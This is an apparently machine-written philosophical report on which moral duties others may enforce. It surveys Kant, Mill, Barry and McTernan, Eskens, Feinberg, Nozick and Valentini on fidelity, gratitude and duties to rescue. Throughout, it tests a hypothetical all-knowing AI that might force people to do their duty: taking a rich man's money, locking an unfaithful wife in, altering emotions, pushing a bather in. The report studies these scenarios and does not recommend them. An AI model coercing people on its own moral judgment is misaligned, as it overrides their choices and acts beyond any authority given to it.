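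Kant supplies the answer to Mill that was missing from the argument about the AI. Mill thought that people have no ground for complaint when others force them to do their duty. On Kant's view the rich man does have one, because the AI has subjected his choice to its own when he had not subjected anyone to his. The AI can't answer this complaint by pointing out that it was right about his duty or that it was gentle.

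The complaint depends on a fairly narrow idea of freedom. A starving woman with no money has very few options, so someone who thinks freedom consists in having real options will say the rich man could make her freer and refuses to. Kant would say that nobody's choice constrains her. But if she reaches for the rich man's bread, he may stop her by force, so his property puts some of her choices under his control. Kant has to show that a universal law would allow property on these terms.

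### Rights without enforcement

Kant discusses a kind of right without compulsion, which he calls equity. In one example, the partners in a trading company have agreed to share the profits equally, but one has done more than the others and lost more as a result. In another, a servant receives his promised wages at the end of the year in coins that have lost much of their value. Kant thinks both men can appeal to a right and are not merely asking for kindness. But a judge can't award them anything, because the contract doesn't settle how much more they should get. Kant calls equity a "dumb goddess" for this reason.

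Whether an AI could do what the judge can't depends on why the judge can't do it. Kant says that a court may not support what people have good reason to recognise as right in itself, which suggests that there is a fair sum but the court has no way to establish it. An AI that knew the whole of morality might then work out the sum and make the employer pay it. But Kant also stresses that the servant's contract contained nothing on the point. If a right to a particular sum has to come from the agreement, there may be no sum for the AI to discover.

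Interpreters also disagree about whether anyone can enforce the duty to enter a civil condition. Kant reads the maxim "give each his own" as a duty to join a society that secures what belongs to each person against everyone else. He counts this as a duty of right, but some interpreters deny that anyone can enforce it in principle, presumably because no public authority exists to enforce it until people have fulfilled it. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* defends the opposite view, that anyone may compel others to enter a state with them and to maintain it. On this view, rulers have no superior who can compel them, so only their own respect for the moral law can make them rule justly. Kant probably would not have welcomed an AI as that superior, even if it seemed to fit the role, because he objected to one-sided enforcement and denied a right to rebel.

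### Duties to oneself

Kant tends to equate duties of right with perfect duties and duties of virtue with imperfect ones. But as Willaschek observes, the main text of the *Doctrine of Virtue* begins with a book on *perfect* duties to oneself, including the duty not to kill oneself. This duty forbids a definite act, so it doesn't look like a duty of virtue. It doesn't look like a duty of right either, because right concerns the relation between one person's choice and another's.

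Willaschek finds the same gap among duties to other people, such as telling the truth, keeping a friend's secret and warning someone of danger. Kant says explicitly that, for the purposes of right, an untruth counts as a lie only if it directly violates someone's right, as when a man falsely claims that another person has made a contract with him. In other cases, Kant thinks listeners are free to believe the speaker or not.

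Hirsch argues that Kant should have allowed people to use force to prevent suicide. Suppose a woman grabs the arm of a man who is about to kill himself. He has a right to resist her only if she is wronging him, and she is wronging him only if he has a right to kill himself. But he has a perfect duty not to kill himself, so he has no such right. Hirsch accepts that the man owes this duty only to himself, and that nobody else has the standing to order him, under threat, to fulfil it. He does owe it to the woman not to fight her off, because she is acting within her own innate freedom and resisting her would violate it. Strictly speaking, she is enforcing her own right rather than his duty. Hirsch admits that Kant did not mean to defend this conclusion.

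If the argument works, it also works for many other duties. It seems that nobody has a right to do what a perfect duty forbids, so physically stopping them never wrongs them. But "he must not do this" does not imply "he has no right that others let him do it". Under Kant's Universal Principle, an action is right if it can coexist with other people's freedom, and a suicide that breaks no obligation to anyone else seems to meet this condition. In that case, ethics forbids the man to kill himself, and right forbids the woman to stop him. These prohibitions don't contradict each other, since they apply to different people.

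But Kant's own list of juridical duties gives Hirsch some support. The list begins with a duty to live honourably, which Kant explains as a duty not to make oneself a mere means for others. If right includes such a duty, it covers at least some of what people do to themselves.

Even so, the argument would support an AI less than a human rescuer. The man has to tolerate the woman's grip because she is a person with innate freedom. Unless the AI is also a person, it has no such freedom for him to violate, and he may push it away as he would any object.

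### Whether right is part of morality

Scholars disagree about where Kant's principle of right comes from. Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, argues that it follows from the foundation of Kant's moral philosophy, and that right is the part of morality that others may enforce. *Morality, Right, and Responsibility* gives one way to make the connection. Morality requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means, and humanity is the capacity to set one's own ends. So each person has a right to the outward freedom that setting ends requires, as far as everyone else can have the same freedom.

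Willaschek agrees that Kant officially treats right as a part of morality, but he finds a second view in the same book, on which the principle of right is a basic law of practical reason, similar to the moral law but independent of it. He points out that Kant never says he is deriving the principle of right from the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality, and does not mention the categorical imperative in the sections that introduce right. Kant also calls the law of right a postulate incapable of further proof, which would be odd if he thought he could prove it from the moral law.

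Willaschek's main philosophical argument is that the authorization to coerce can't come from a moral justification of coercion, because such a justification has to assume the notion of right if it is to cover actions that are neither forbidden nor required. Most of what people do falls into this category, though the categorical imperative may allow people to use force against those who stop them from doing their duty. An owner may use force to recover something from a thief, but two climbers who each want to be the first to reach a summit may not hold each other back. The owner has no duty to get his property back, and the climbers have no duty to reach the summit, so the difference must be explained by the owner's right rather than by any duty.

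Guyer's side can reply that if morality first establishes a right to freedom, and property rights then develop from it, morality can explain why the owner and the climber are in different positions. Willaschek would answer that property needs its own postulate, which Kant says does not follow from the concept of right. Willaschek also mentions a 1793 lecture in which Kant did seem to justify coercion by testing its maxim as a universal law. Kant's example was a man who refuses to honour a deal for corn because the price has fallen. The argument does not appear in the 1797 book. Willaschek thinks Kant probably noticed its weaknesses, but Kant may have left it out for other reasons.

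*Morality, Right, and Responsibility* contains a more general argument against independence. Kant recognises only two kinds of practical reason, morality and self-love, and he rejects Hobbes's attempt to found the state on self-love, so right must come from morality. This argument is effective against anyone who bases Kantian right on prudence, but less so against Willaschek, who thinks that right expresses human autonomy just as the moral law does. Even if people have only two basic motives, pure reason might give them more than one basic law.

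Hirsch raises a similar objection with Kant's example of a nation of devils, who are intelligent but entirely selfish. The devils could set up a legal system that kept them in order, but they would have no idea of being obliged to obey it. Hirsch thinks they would not be persons in Kant's sense, so coercing them would raise no moral problem. He concludes that without morality Kant couldn't explain why coercion needs a justification at all.

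Hirsch notes that Arthur Ripstein, in *Force and Freedom* (2009), shares some of the doubts about deriving the authorization to coerce from the categorical imperative. Ripstein bases his interpretation on the idea that nobody should be another person's master. On such readings, the entitlement to coerce others is just the entitlement to have them use their freedom consistently with one's own.

These readings limit a superior agent in different ways. If Guyer is right, an AI that knows the whole of morality also knows which part of it is enforceable. If it forced the rich man to give, it would act immorally, because it would fail to respect him as someone who sets his own ends. On Ripstein's reading, an AI that enforced every duty would be everybody's master, however wise it was.

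If Willaschek's alternative view is correct, the AI's moral knowledge doesn't authorise it to coerce anyone, since even the permission to stop an assault comes from right and not from the moral law. This looks like the strictest limit, but if right is separate from the moral law, an AI that acts only on correct morality might seem free to ignore right. Kant can answer this, because he thinks ethics obliges everyone to make the fulfilment of right a principle of their conduct. The AI would then have a moral duty to respect limits that it could not have derived from the moral law alone.

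### Assault, rescue, giving and fidelity

On all these readings, the AI may restrain the man who is about to assault a stranger, if it may act as an enforcer at all.

The bather is a harder case. The water threatens the child, and the bather hinders nobody's freedom by staying on the shore, so forcing him to wade in would not hinder a hindrance. Kant's test thus gives the same result as Smith's appeal to resentment. The bather would be like the debtor only if the child already had a right to his help, which is what people dispute. Calling rescue a duty of virtue doesn't help, because the bather has to perform one definite act now and can do so without adopting any new end. His duty resembles the duty to warn someone of danger, for which Willaschek could find no place in Kant's system. Anyone who is sure that the AI may force the bather to act has some reason to think that Kant's test leaves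 something out.

The rich man gets the clearest protection. The AI may argue with him and tell him exactly whom his money would save, but it may not take money that is rightfully his. If he got the money by fraud, the AI would be hindering a hindrance by returning it to the people he defrauded.

Kant's theory seems, worryingly, to give the husband in the monogamous marriage an enforceable right to his wife's fidelity, because she promised it. Willaschek asks why people may enforce a contract but not a friend's promise to proofread a manuscript, when both are morally binding. Hirsch replies that on Kant's principles even a promise to help a friend move house is enforceable, unless the friends have agreed on some exception. The same reasoning seems to apply to a vow of fidelity. Kant accepts something very close to this later in the *Doctrine of Right*, where he says that if one spouse leaves,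 the other may bring them back, much as an owner may retrieve a thing.

On that view, an AI that locked the front door to keep the wife in might only be protecting what was already her husband's. A Kantian who finds this unacceptable could appeal to the duty not to make oneself a mere means for others. Perhaps a person cannot give anyone else enforceable control over her own body and intimate life, so the wife's vow created a duty but no right to compel her. But her protection then depends on what people can transfer to each other by promising, which the Universal Principle of Right does not specify.

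## Why some duties may not be enforced

A wife who is about to be unfaithful is a difficult case for natural lawyers, for Mill and for Kant. Her husband seems to have a right to her fidelity, yet hardly anyone thinks that he or anybody else may lock her in. In Barry and McTernan's description of this puzzle of enforceability, people who call her duty unenforceable think that compelling her would transgress *her* rights. This is a stronger claim than that force would be unwise or unkind, and it is puzzling because the force would only stop her from doing something she must not do anyway.

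One could explain why nobody may use force against infidelity by denying that infidelity is wrong. Thaysen quotes the legal moralist Michael Moore, who thinks that many of society's conventions about sex have nothing to do with morality. But Thaysen defines infidelity as something the partner has not consented to, so sex that an open relationship allows doesn't count. The wrong then has less to do with sex than with how the partner is treated. Infidelity often breaks an explicit or implicit promise, it predictably hurts the partner, and it can upset decisions about where to live and work that the partner made believing the other was faithful. Anyone who accepts these reasons needs another explanation of why nobody may use force.

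Barry and McTernan consider three ways to explain why some duties seem unenforceable. Philosophers can look for a feature that separates enforceable from unenforceable duties. They can deny that any duty is unenforceable, and say that some only seem so because of limits on who may enforce them and how. Or they can appeal to the burdens enforcement would place on society.

### Looking for a feature

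Barry and McTernan examine a range of proposals about which features are necessary or sufficient to make a duty enforceable or unenforceable, and find none of them plausible. It is easy to find objections to the most natural proposals.

Importance doesn't seem to explain why people may enforce some duties and not others. Cruft measures importance partly by how much effort a duty calls for and partly by how readily it overrides other considerations. On either measure, the duty not to kill ranks far above the duty not to grumble, which seems right. But a shopkeeper may take a chocolate bar out of the hand of a customer who hasn't paid for it, though very little depends on it. The wife's duty matters much more to everyone concerned, yet her husband may not hold her by the arm to enforce it.

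Harm doesn't explain which duties may be enforced either. Serious harm isn't enough to make a duty enforceable, since fidelity is unenforceable even though infidelity can do serious harm. Thaysen notes that infidelity commonly makes deceived partners feel ashamed, undesirable and inadequate, that some develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder, and that it is the most common cause of divorce across 160 cultures. Harm isn't necessary either, because an owner may put out a stranger who lets himself into an empty house, reads there for an hour and leaves no trace, although he harms nobody.

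Suppose a man rings a widow every night and pretends to be her dead husband. Others may surely stop him by force if he won't stop when they ask, even though he touches neither her body nor her property. So harm to people's bodies or property isn't the only kind that counts, and a deceived husband's suffering can't be dismissed just because it comes from what he finds out and how he feels about it.

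Cruft points out that we cannot identify the enforceable duties as the ones owed to someone in particular, since people owe gratitude and romantic fidelity to particular people, just as they owe it to particular people not to kill them. The philosopher Leif Wenar, whom Cruft cites, holds that only some of the duties owed to particular people correspond to rights, and that all of those are enforceable. But his reason for denying that the others correspond to rights is that they are unenforceable. On this view, the husband has no right to his wife's fidelity because he may not compel her, so his lack of a right cannot explain why he may not compel her. Wolff's definition of a perfect right has the same problem.

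Special relationships also don't explain why some duties may not be enforced. The wife has her duty because she married this man, but parents also have special duties to their children, and a court may make them pay for their children's food. It doesn't matter that she took on the duty voluntarily, because people who sign contracts do too, and their duties may be enforced.

A more promising idea is that people may not enforce duties about what someone does with her own body and in her intimate life. This at least identifies something disturbing about the locked door. But the proposal covers too much, because the duty not to force sex on anyone concerns intimate life as much as any duty does, and everyone may enforce it. Restricting the proposal to what a person does with a willing partner would make it fit infidelity but not gratitude, since thanking a stranger for returning a wallet isn't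 intimate.

That may not be a serious defect, because different duties could be unenforceable for different reasons. But a defender of the proposal still has to explain why a promise can give a creditor enforceable control over a debtor's money but can't give a husband enforceable control over his wife's intimate conduct. Listing intimate conduct as an exception would only restate people's existing conviction without explaining it.

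### Who may enforce a duty, and how

Perhaps people think some duties are unenforceable only because they imagine the wrong enforcer or too much force. On Barry and McTernan's second strategy, for every duty there is someone who may sometimes enforce it, but duties differ in who that is and what means they may use.

An example from Eskens fits this strategy well. A man has promised to meet a friend at the pub. That evening he would rather stay in, although the friend is already on the way. His spouse may not threaten to hit him, but Eskens thinks the spouse may lift him off the couch and push him towards the door. Someone who pictured the police dragging him to the pub would call his promise unenforceable, but would be overlooking the milder force his spouse may use.

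It is hard to find an equivalent of that push for the unfaithful wife. The police, passing strangers and a friend who takes her car keys all seem to be the wrong enforcers. Her husband has the best claim to enforce her duty of fidelity, because she owes it to him, but he would probably be the most alarming enforcer of all if he barred the door.

He may, however, tell her that he will leave her if she goes. This makes infidelity worse for her, so it counts as coercion in the neutral sense, and few people would object to it. His threat is permissible because he is free to end the marriage anyway, and he gains no power from her duty that he would otherwise lack. Under the duty not to assault people, by contrast, a bystander may do something to the attacker, such as pinning him to the ground, that would ordinarily violate his rights. A defender of the second strategy could still say that the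 husband's threat is a way of enforcing fidelity. But if people may enforce fidelity only in ways that would violate nobody's rights in any case, then calling it enforceable doesn't make it resemble the duty not to assault.

Barry and McTernan find this strategy largely unsuccessful. Gold, in *A Moral Rights Theory of Private Law*, starts from the opposite assumption. He argues that the law of torts, contracts and property lets people exercise "moral enforcement rights", which they have when they may legitimately coerce someone into complying with a moral duty. But he also says that not all relationships involve such rights, so he too would have to explain what distinguishes the ones that do.

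Cruft defends a more refined version of the second strategy. In this version, a person's choice to violate a duty deserves no respect in itself, but independent values such as romantic love can still rule out forcing them to comply.

### What enforcement would cost

The third strategy appeals to the effects of enforcing a duty on the many people besides the one who has it. If the state enforced marital fidelity, it would have to watch bedrooms and hotels, neighbours would inform on each other, and some couples would presumably decide not to marry. On this view, the duty to be faithful differs from the duty not to assault people mainly because enforcing fidelity would do so much damage.

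Moore's theory of the criminal law shows how such an approach might work in detail. According to Thaysen, Moore thinks that every moral wrong gives the state some reason to criminalise it. This reason is stronger the more the wrongdoers deserve punishment, which depends on how wrong the act is and how culpable they are. Moore weighs it against reasons for leaving people alone. There may be reasonable doubt about whether the act is wrong. It may be impossible to write a clear, public and general law against it. Punishing people is unfair if they had no fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. A criminal ban also takes away liberty, which people need to direct their own lives, and most people prefer to make their own decisions. Enforcement also takes money and sacrifices other values. Such considerations can explain why nobody should prosecute a shopper for jumping the queue in a supermarket.

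Thaysen argues that none of the reasons on Moore's list is enough to protect infidelity from criminalisation. He allows that Moore may have overlooked some other value, but thinks it is unclear what that would be. His argument concerns punishing infidelity, not forcibly preventing it, and someone who gives more weight than Moore does to the harm of policing marriages could resist it. Still, it suggests that the drawbacks of enforcing a duty may not be enough to rule out enforcement. Infidelity can do very serious damage, and the drawbacks of enforcing fidelity would have to outweigh it.

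Barry and McTernan think the third strategy has some promise, but they warn that it requires controversial moral commitments. Part of the controversy is that burdens on neighbours and taxpayers can explain why forcing the wife would be a bad idea, but they don't yet explain the puzzling part, which is why it would wrong *her*. Mill could acknowledge all these burdens and still deny that she has a complaint.

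To close this gap, a defender of the third strategy could hold that people's rights against force depend on social costs. For example, a person might have a right against being forced to fulfil a certain kind of duty if, and only if, a general practice of enforcing duties of that kind would do more harm than good. The wife would then have a real complaint, since whoever locked her in would violate her right. But many people would reject this explanation of her right. They think she may decide whom she sleeps with because it is her life, regardless of what it would cost to police hotels. The account also implies that she would lose the right if enforcement became cheap and harmless enough.

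Barry and McTernan end by considering what to do if the puzzle has no solution. One response is to give up one of the convictions that create it, though people disagree about which are secure. Thaysen reports that the legal philosopher Antony Duff treats it as obvious that adultery should not be a crime, and uses that judgement to test theories of criminal law. Someone less sure of that judgement could accept that fidelity is enforceable.

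### Gratitude, apology and forgiveness

Eskens examines duties to express an attitude, such as gratitude to a benefactor, remorse to a victim or forgiveness to a repentant wrongdoer. Many philosophers consider these clear examples of unenforceable duties. Christopher Wellman infers that gratitude must be a virtue and not a duty, because we would never force anyone to show it, however great their debt. Others infer from such examples that people can owe someone a duty without that person having a right to it. Eskens thinks the examples don't support these conclusions, because she thinks it is sometimes permissible to enforce such duties. She finds that philosophers who deny this say little to defend their view, and reconstructs four arguments on their behalf.

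The Control Argument relies on the fact that nobody can summon an emotion at will. If a person can fulfil a duty to express remorse only by feeling it, threatening him will at most produce the words "I'm sorry". Eskens replies that people can often bring emotions about indirectly, by thinking about their reasons for having them or by putting themselves in a situation that triggers them. A third party could make a wrongdoer listen to an account of what he did, or arrange for him to run into his victim. She also suggests that an insincere expression is sometimes enough. If someone receives a thoughtful gift, feels no gratitude and can't change that, acting convincingly grateful may be all that is required of him.

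Eskens admits that both replies are controversial, and they are the weakest she offers. Forcing someone to listen may make remorse more likely, but it may also just make him angry. A benefactor who discovered that the gratitude was faked might reasonably feel that she had never received what she was owed. Eskens has a better reply about people who already have the right emotion but fail to express it. An enforcer doesn't have to produce any feeling in them, so the Control Argument doesn't apply.

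Duff raises a related objection to court-ordered apologies, that nothing a court merely does to an offender can count as *his* apologising. Eskens answers with the example of a man who has promised to give a speech at a friend's wedding, loses his nerve and tries to escape. The other guests can pressure him by tapping a glass and announcing that he will now speak, but they can't give his speech for him. Coercion in general gets people to do something themselves, so if Duff's point ruled out enforcement, it would rule out all enforcement by coercion.

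Eskens also claims, less convincingly, that other people can sometimes fulfil these duties on someone's behalf. She thinks that if a woman's spouse forgets to thank a benefactor, the woman can discharge the duty by secretly sending a card in the spouse's name, as long as the benefactor never finds out. But if the card discharges the duty, it is unclear why the benefactor finding out would matter.

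The Value Argument is that forced thanks and apologies are worthless because their value depends on a motive that comes from within. Eskens's main answer is the case of Amy, the ashamed woman whose friend pushes her back into the room to make her apologise. The push helps Amy act on a motive she already has. A sceptic can object that Amy still apologises because of the push, which is the wrong reason. Eskens concedes that the apology is probably worth less than a spontaneous one, but argues that it still has some value, partly because it gives the victim recognition.

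She compares it to keeping a promise to call one's mother on Sunday only because one's spouse gave a reminder. The mother is still happy about the call. The comparison is slightly flawed, because a reminder, unlike a push, leaves a person free to decide. Amy's case is strong enough without the comparison, but applies only to people whom shame, fear, pressure or distraction has kept from doing what they want to do. If a friend dragged an unrepentant Amy into the room, most of the value would be lost.

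The Grounds Argument depends on who does the forcing. We owe gratitude for kindness, but a benefactor who demands thanks may show that he wasn't being kind, in which case we don't owe him thanks. Similarly, a wrongdoer who demands forgiveness may show that he still wants to impose his will on his victim. The argument doesn't apply to duties to apologise, because a wrongdoer owes his victim an apology whatever the victim's attitude towards him.

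Eskens replies with the example of Bob, who has wronged his neighbour Björn by holding many loud parties. Bob apologises sincerely and does all he can to make up for it, but months later Björn still shuns him. Björn badly wants to attend a social event, and Bob tells him that he may come only if he treats Bob normally again. Eskens thinks that Bob is coercing Björn out of irritation, not malice, and that Björn therefore still has the duty to forgive him.

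However, Bob's message is a doubtful example of enforcement. He may invite whomever he likes to his own event, so his condition looks like the husband's threat to leave, which people may make whether or not anyone has a duty. Eskens also has a simpler reply, which is the most important one for the AI. If Björn's spouse pressures him, the spouse's motives can't change whether Bob deserves forgiveness. The Grounds Argument therefore limits, at most, what benefactors and wrongdoers may do for themselves.

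The Latitude Argument concerns people's freedom to choose how they express an attitude such as gratitude. A woman whose life someone has saved may say thank you, write a letter or cook a meal. R. Jay Wallace observes that her benefactor can't insist on dinner at a nice restaurant on a day he chooses, even if such a dinner would fulfil her duty. If she has no duty to do any particular one of these things, it may seem that nobody can rightly force her to do it.

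Eskens answers that an enforcer can let the person choose how to fulfil the duty. In her example, Chloe keeps putting off thanking Chiara, who saved her life, until Chloe's spouse threatens to cancel their holiday unless she does something about it by the end of the week. Eskens adds that others may sometimes force a particular act if the person would otherwise do nothing, as with the rescuer who can save either Dan or Dunya. But the rescue case may not show that others can force someone to write a thank-you letter, since the urgency of saving a life may be what justifies choosing for the rescuer.

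Eskens's example shows that a duty can lose its latitude when time runs out. Ezra once saved Elliot's company at great cost to himself, and Elliot has been too proud to thank him. Now Ezra is dying, and Elliot sits at his bedside and says nothing. If he doesn't thank Ezra now, he never will. A friend tells Elliot to thank Ezra, which is a demand but not yet force.

Eskens has shown that none of these arguments rules out enforcing a whole type of duty, though she accepts that they may rule it out in many particular cases. Her examples also use rather mild means, except for one in which a bystander lies to Fritz about a large reward so that he will rescue Farah from a fire. Farah had earlier saved Fritz at great risk to herself, and Eskens thinks gratitude requires him to take a slightly greater risk for her than he would have to for a stranger. A sceptic could say that the lie is permissible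 because it saves Farah's life, not because Fritz owes her gratitude. But without the gratitude, Fritz would have no duty to run that risk, so there would be nothing to enforce.

### What an abler enforcer would change

The discussion so far does not cover enforcement by a superior agent. To address that case, this report sorts the explanations by whether they rest on an enforcer's limits, which an AI could overcome, or on something about the duty and the person who has it. This sorting is the report's own, not Barry and McTernan's or Eskens's.

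| Reason for not forcing someone | Would greater ability remove it? |
|---|---|
| The enforcer may be wrong about what the person ought to do | Yes, and the scenario already assumes so |
| Enforcement costs a great deal of money and effort | Yes, almost entirely |
| The available means would injure or terrify people | Largely, if the AI can act gently and precisely |
| Finding out about violations requires spying | Only in part, because people can object to a watcher who never makes a mistake |
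| Outsiders can't produce the required emotion | Perhaps, if the AI can alter emotions |
| The person may choose how to fulfil the duty | Not the freedom itself, but the AI could leave the choice open or wait until one option remains |
| The act is valuable because the person does it from her own motive | No, though the AI could pick out people like Amy, who already have the motive |
| This part of life is the person's own to decide about | No |

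Many of Moore's reasons against criminalisation belong near the top of the table. An AI would have no reasonable doubts about what is wrong, and it could judge each case separately without needing a general law. It would also cost very little to run compared with a police force that investigated every marriage. But people would still lose liberty. According to Thaysen, the goods that Moore thinks liberty serves include people's preference for making their own decisions free of coercion. An AI that coerced people efficiently would frustrate this preference at least as thoroughly as a clumsy police officer, and probably far more often.

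An AI's ability to enforce duties could also have social drawbacks, even if the AI made no mistakes and hurt nobody. If everyone knew that an AI would stop them from breaking any promise, friends could no longer learn much about each other from the promises they kept.

The third strategy therefore gives the wife only conditional protection. If she has a right against compulsion because enforcing fidelity damages society, then an AI that removed the damage would remove the right. A defender can point to the costs that would remain, but her right would then depend on how far the engineering had advanced. Some people will accept that the AI could rightly lock the door once the damage was gone. Those who are sure that this would still wrong her need an explanation from the bottom of the table.

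Eskens's four arguments don't directly explain why the AI may not force the wife to be faithful. She can fulfil her duty by not going to meet her lover, whatever she feels, so the Control Argument doesn't rule out forcing her. The AI isn't her husband, so its conduct has no bearing on whether he deserves her fidelity. She also has no latitude, because she knows exactly what she must not do.

That leaves the Value Argument. A husband usually wants his wife to be faithful because she wants to be, and locking her in wouldn't give him that. An AI might try to change her desires instead. Arrell discusses a more modest proposal of this kind, which would combine biochemical methods with relationship counselling to make people more faithful. He thinks the case for it depends partly on whether it would make their partners less vulnerable, and he questions whether it would. One possible reason for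 doubt is that the husband would know his wife was staying because of what somebody had done to her, and that she might leave if it wore off.

But this shows only that the husband wouldn't get everything he wanted, not that the AI would wrong his wife by locking the door. He might still prefer a locked door to an affair. Force can prevent much misery even if it can't produce the most valuable kind of fidelity, just as a bailiff can feed orphans without making a miser care about them. If the AI must still leave the door open, the reason has to involve the wife's own claim to decide, and not only what her fidelity would be worth to her husband.

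## Whether people may be forced to help others

The unfaithful wife's claim to decide for herself is easier to respect because nobody will die if she decides badly. A bather who refuses to save a drowning child makes the same claim, but if others respect it, the child will die. Many people who would never lock the wife in to keep her faithful would push the bather into the water to make him help.

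The law treats duties to help rather inconsistently. Valentini's *Social Samaritan Justice* compares two events that followed Hurricane Sandy. In October 2012, floodwater on Staten Island pulled two small boys away from their mother, Glenda Moore. She knocked on several doors, but nobody helped her, and the boys died. New York could not prosecute the people who ignored her, because its law does not enforce the duty to help strangers. Three months later Congress set aside $51 billion for the storm's victims, which forced taxpayers to help strangers.

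An argument for forcing people to help may work for easy rescues but not for general beneficence, or the reverse. In an easy rescue, one person can save another from immediate danger with little sacrifice, and it is clear who has to do what. General beneficence covers everyone in need, and nobody can help them all.

### The case for pushing the bather in

Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that a "bad Samaritan", who ignores someone he could easily save, violates that person's rights. He rejected the view that strangers owe us only non-interference, whose defenders say that a rescuer confers a benefit and nobody has a right to a stranger's gifts. Feinberg replied that pulling a drowning child out of the water is unlike giving her a present, because it prevents her from losing what she already has. He was defending criminal penalties for failing to rescue, but if the child has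 a right to a bystander's help, someone who forces him to rescue her seems to protect that right much as a bailiff protects a creditor's.

According to Valentini, Cécile Fabre argues that if needy people have a right to some of the resources of the well-off, then people in danger also have a right to the bodily services of those who can help. Anyone who thinks the state may take a week's wages for the poor therefore needs to explain why it may not demand two minutes of swimming. On Fabre's view, the push enforces a duty of justice. But her argument is conditional, so someone who is sure that the bather may refuse could use it to reject the tax.

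In *The Case for a Duty to Rescue*, Weinrib (1980) argues that common-law courts should recognise a duty of easy rescue. He accepts that harming someone really differs from failing to help, but he doesn't think the difference is between acting and not acting. A driver who fails to brake and a man who refuses to throw a rope to a drowning swimmer both fail to act, but the driver helped to create the danger, while the swimmer would have been in danger even if the man had never come by.

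The usual objection to a duty to rescue is that it takes away the rescuer's liberty. Weinrib answers that the law protects this liberty mainly so that people can bargain over what they do for each other. In an emergency nobody can buy help on ordinary commercial terms, so a duty to give it takes away little that the law had reason to protect. He limits the duty to emergencies in which helping causes no significant inconvenience. His argument covers a court's judgment after the child has drowned, and he doesn't discuss pushing anyone. Still, if a court may make the bather pay for refusing to help, it would be odd to forbid a push that would save the child.

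In *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, Barry and Øverland (2014) hold that nobody may compel a person to do something unless that person has a duty to do it, citing Øverland's *Forced Assistance* (2009) among others. They add that the duty limits how much force others may use. If Bill has a duty to bear a certain burden to save a child, others may impose roughly that burden on him without violating his rights.

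Barry and Øverland measure a rescuer's sacrifice in units of lost well-being, and suppose that a stranger must give up as many as 10 units to save a child's life. Bill could save a child in a river by throwing her a float, which would lose him 1 unit, but he doesn't bother, and the river carries her into rough water where saving her would lose him 15. Someone who had just arrived would not have to give up that much, but Barry and Øverland think Bill does, because he is now partly responsible for her situation. One could calculate his new limit by adding the 9-unit difference between the 10 he could have been required to give up and the 1 he refused to the original 10, which makes 19. They reject this formula as too crude, since it implies that a man who refused to help when helping required exactly 10 units would owe nothing extra later.

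Being forced is also a burden. If Bill must bear a burden of 15 units and coercion itself accounts for *q* of them, others may impose only 15 − *q* more. An AI that coerced people gently would keep *q* small, so it could make Bill do nearly everything he ought to do. But Barry and Øverland give little or no weight to the distress of someone who merely resents having to do what he knows is his duty. They also think others may injure Bill severely if this is the only way to make him press a button that would save the child.

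Their main reason for thinking that Bill's duty may be enforced is that it seems incoherent for him to say that he must bear a cost but that others may not impose it on him. But the unfaithful wife can say that she ought to stay at home and that nobody may lock her in, and most people find that coherent. Barry himself later treated such contrasts as a puzzle in his paper with McTernan. To justify force, the argument needs a feature specific to rescue cases, such as the child's claim to the help, as well as Bill's duty.

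### The case against

Robert Nozick held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people have strong rights over their own bodies and labour. He argued that if others may decide what work a person does and for whom, they become part-owners of that person. On this view, we may tell the bather that he is behaving monstrously, but we may not push him in, because that would treat his body as partly owned by the child and her supporters. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to prevent a catastrophe, by which he meant something worse than an ordinary drowning.

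*Omissions, Acts, and the Duty to Rescue* (2017) makes the narrower claim that there is generally no legal duty to rescue because others may not appropriate people's bodies and property for the general good. This explains why we may pin down an attacker to remove the threat he poses, but perhaps may not push the bather to use his arms.

The self-ownership objection is powerful against taking someone's kidney, but seems weaker against making a bather wade in up to his waist to save a child. Most of us think people have no duty to give up a kidney, whereas the bather already has a duty to do what he would be forced to do. Nozick would answer that a duty doesn't transfer ownership. That is true, but he then has to say that the bather's control over his own arms for two minutes matters more than the child's life, which many people will find harder to believe than any theory of self-ownership.

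Arthur Ripstein objects on Kantian grounds, without assuming that people own themselves as they own a house. He argues that someone who merely declines to help the child does not become her master, but someone who pushes the bather in subjects him to another person's choice.

Ripstein still thinks the state may enforce rescue. In an article from 2000 that Valentini discusses, he argues that citizens owe it to society to support just institutions, which share out misfortunes so that everyone can lead a life of their own. Helping a fellow citizen in an emergency can be one way of doing this. But a private passer-by who pushes the bather in for the child's sake still has no right of the child's to enforce. Yet a bather who doesn't help seems to wrong the *child*. Valentini points out that it would be strange to tell someone who had ignored Glenda Moore that they had wronged society.

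### Who has a right to be rescued

Valentini accepts that rescue should be enforceable, but doubts that people have a right to be helped just because someone nearby could help them. She imagines a guide, Jack, who finds two injured travellers, Tom and Greg. Only Tom had hired him. Jack ought to help them both, but only Tom can point to something that entitles him to Jack's help. Anyone who could have helped Moore could also have helped hundreds of other people by sending them money, so being able to help doesn't settle which of them has a right to be helped.

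If a person had a right only against the only person able to help her, Moore would have had a right if only one neighbour had been at home, and would have lost it as soon as a second came back from work.

Valentini's solution is that needy citizens have a right against the state. Because emergency services can't be everywhere, a bystander sometimes has to act on the state's behalf, as a professor might pay for a visiting speaker's dinner on behalf of the university. A bystander who refuses to help wrongs the victim, and the state may hold him to account. Rescuers could claim a tax deduction so that they don't bear more than their share of the burden.

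On this account, an official could push the bather in for the sake of a child who is a fellow citizen. If the child comes from another country, the bather seems to have only a duty of beneficence, which Valentini thinks others can't enforce without wronging him. She could still defend the push, because she thinks other considerations can outweigh that wrong. But it is hard to believe that whether the bather has a complaint depends on the child's nationality. Perhaps Greg needs no contract either. Everyone has a right against everyone else not to be pushed off a cliff, and a right to easy rescue might similarly hold against anyone who is present and knows of the danger. Several bystanders could then share the duty until one of them acted.

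Most common-law jurisdictions have no general duty to rescue, a position that *Against Samaritan Laws* (Melkevik 2018) defends as part of the classical liberal tradition. Vermont is an exception, but it punishes refusal with only a small fine, whereas some civil-law countries can jail people who refuse. *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law* argues that such penalties do little to move the worst bystanders and can backfire. A man who watched a crime and did nothing may later be willing to tell the police what he saw, unless doing so would expose him to prosecution. An AI that could make the bather act at once would avoid both problems, because it would not rely on the threat of punishment.

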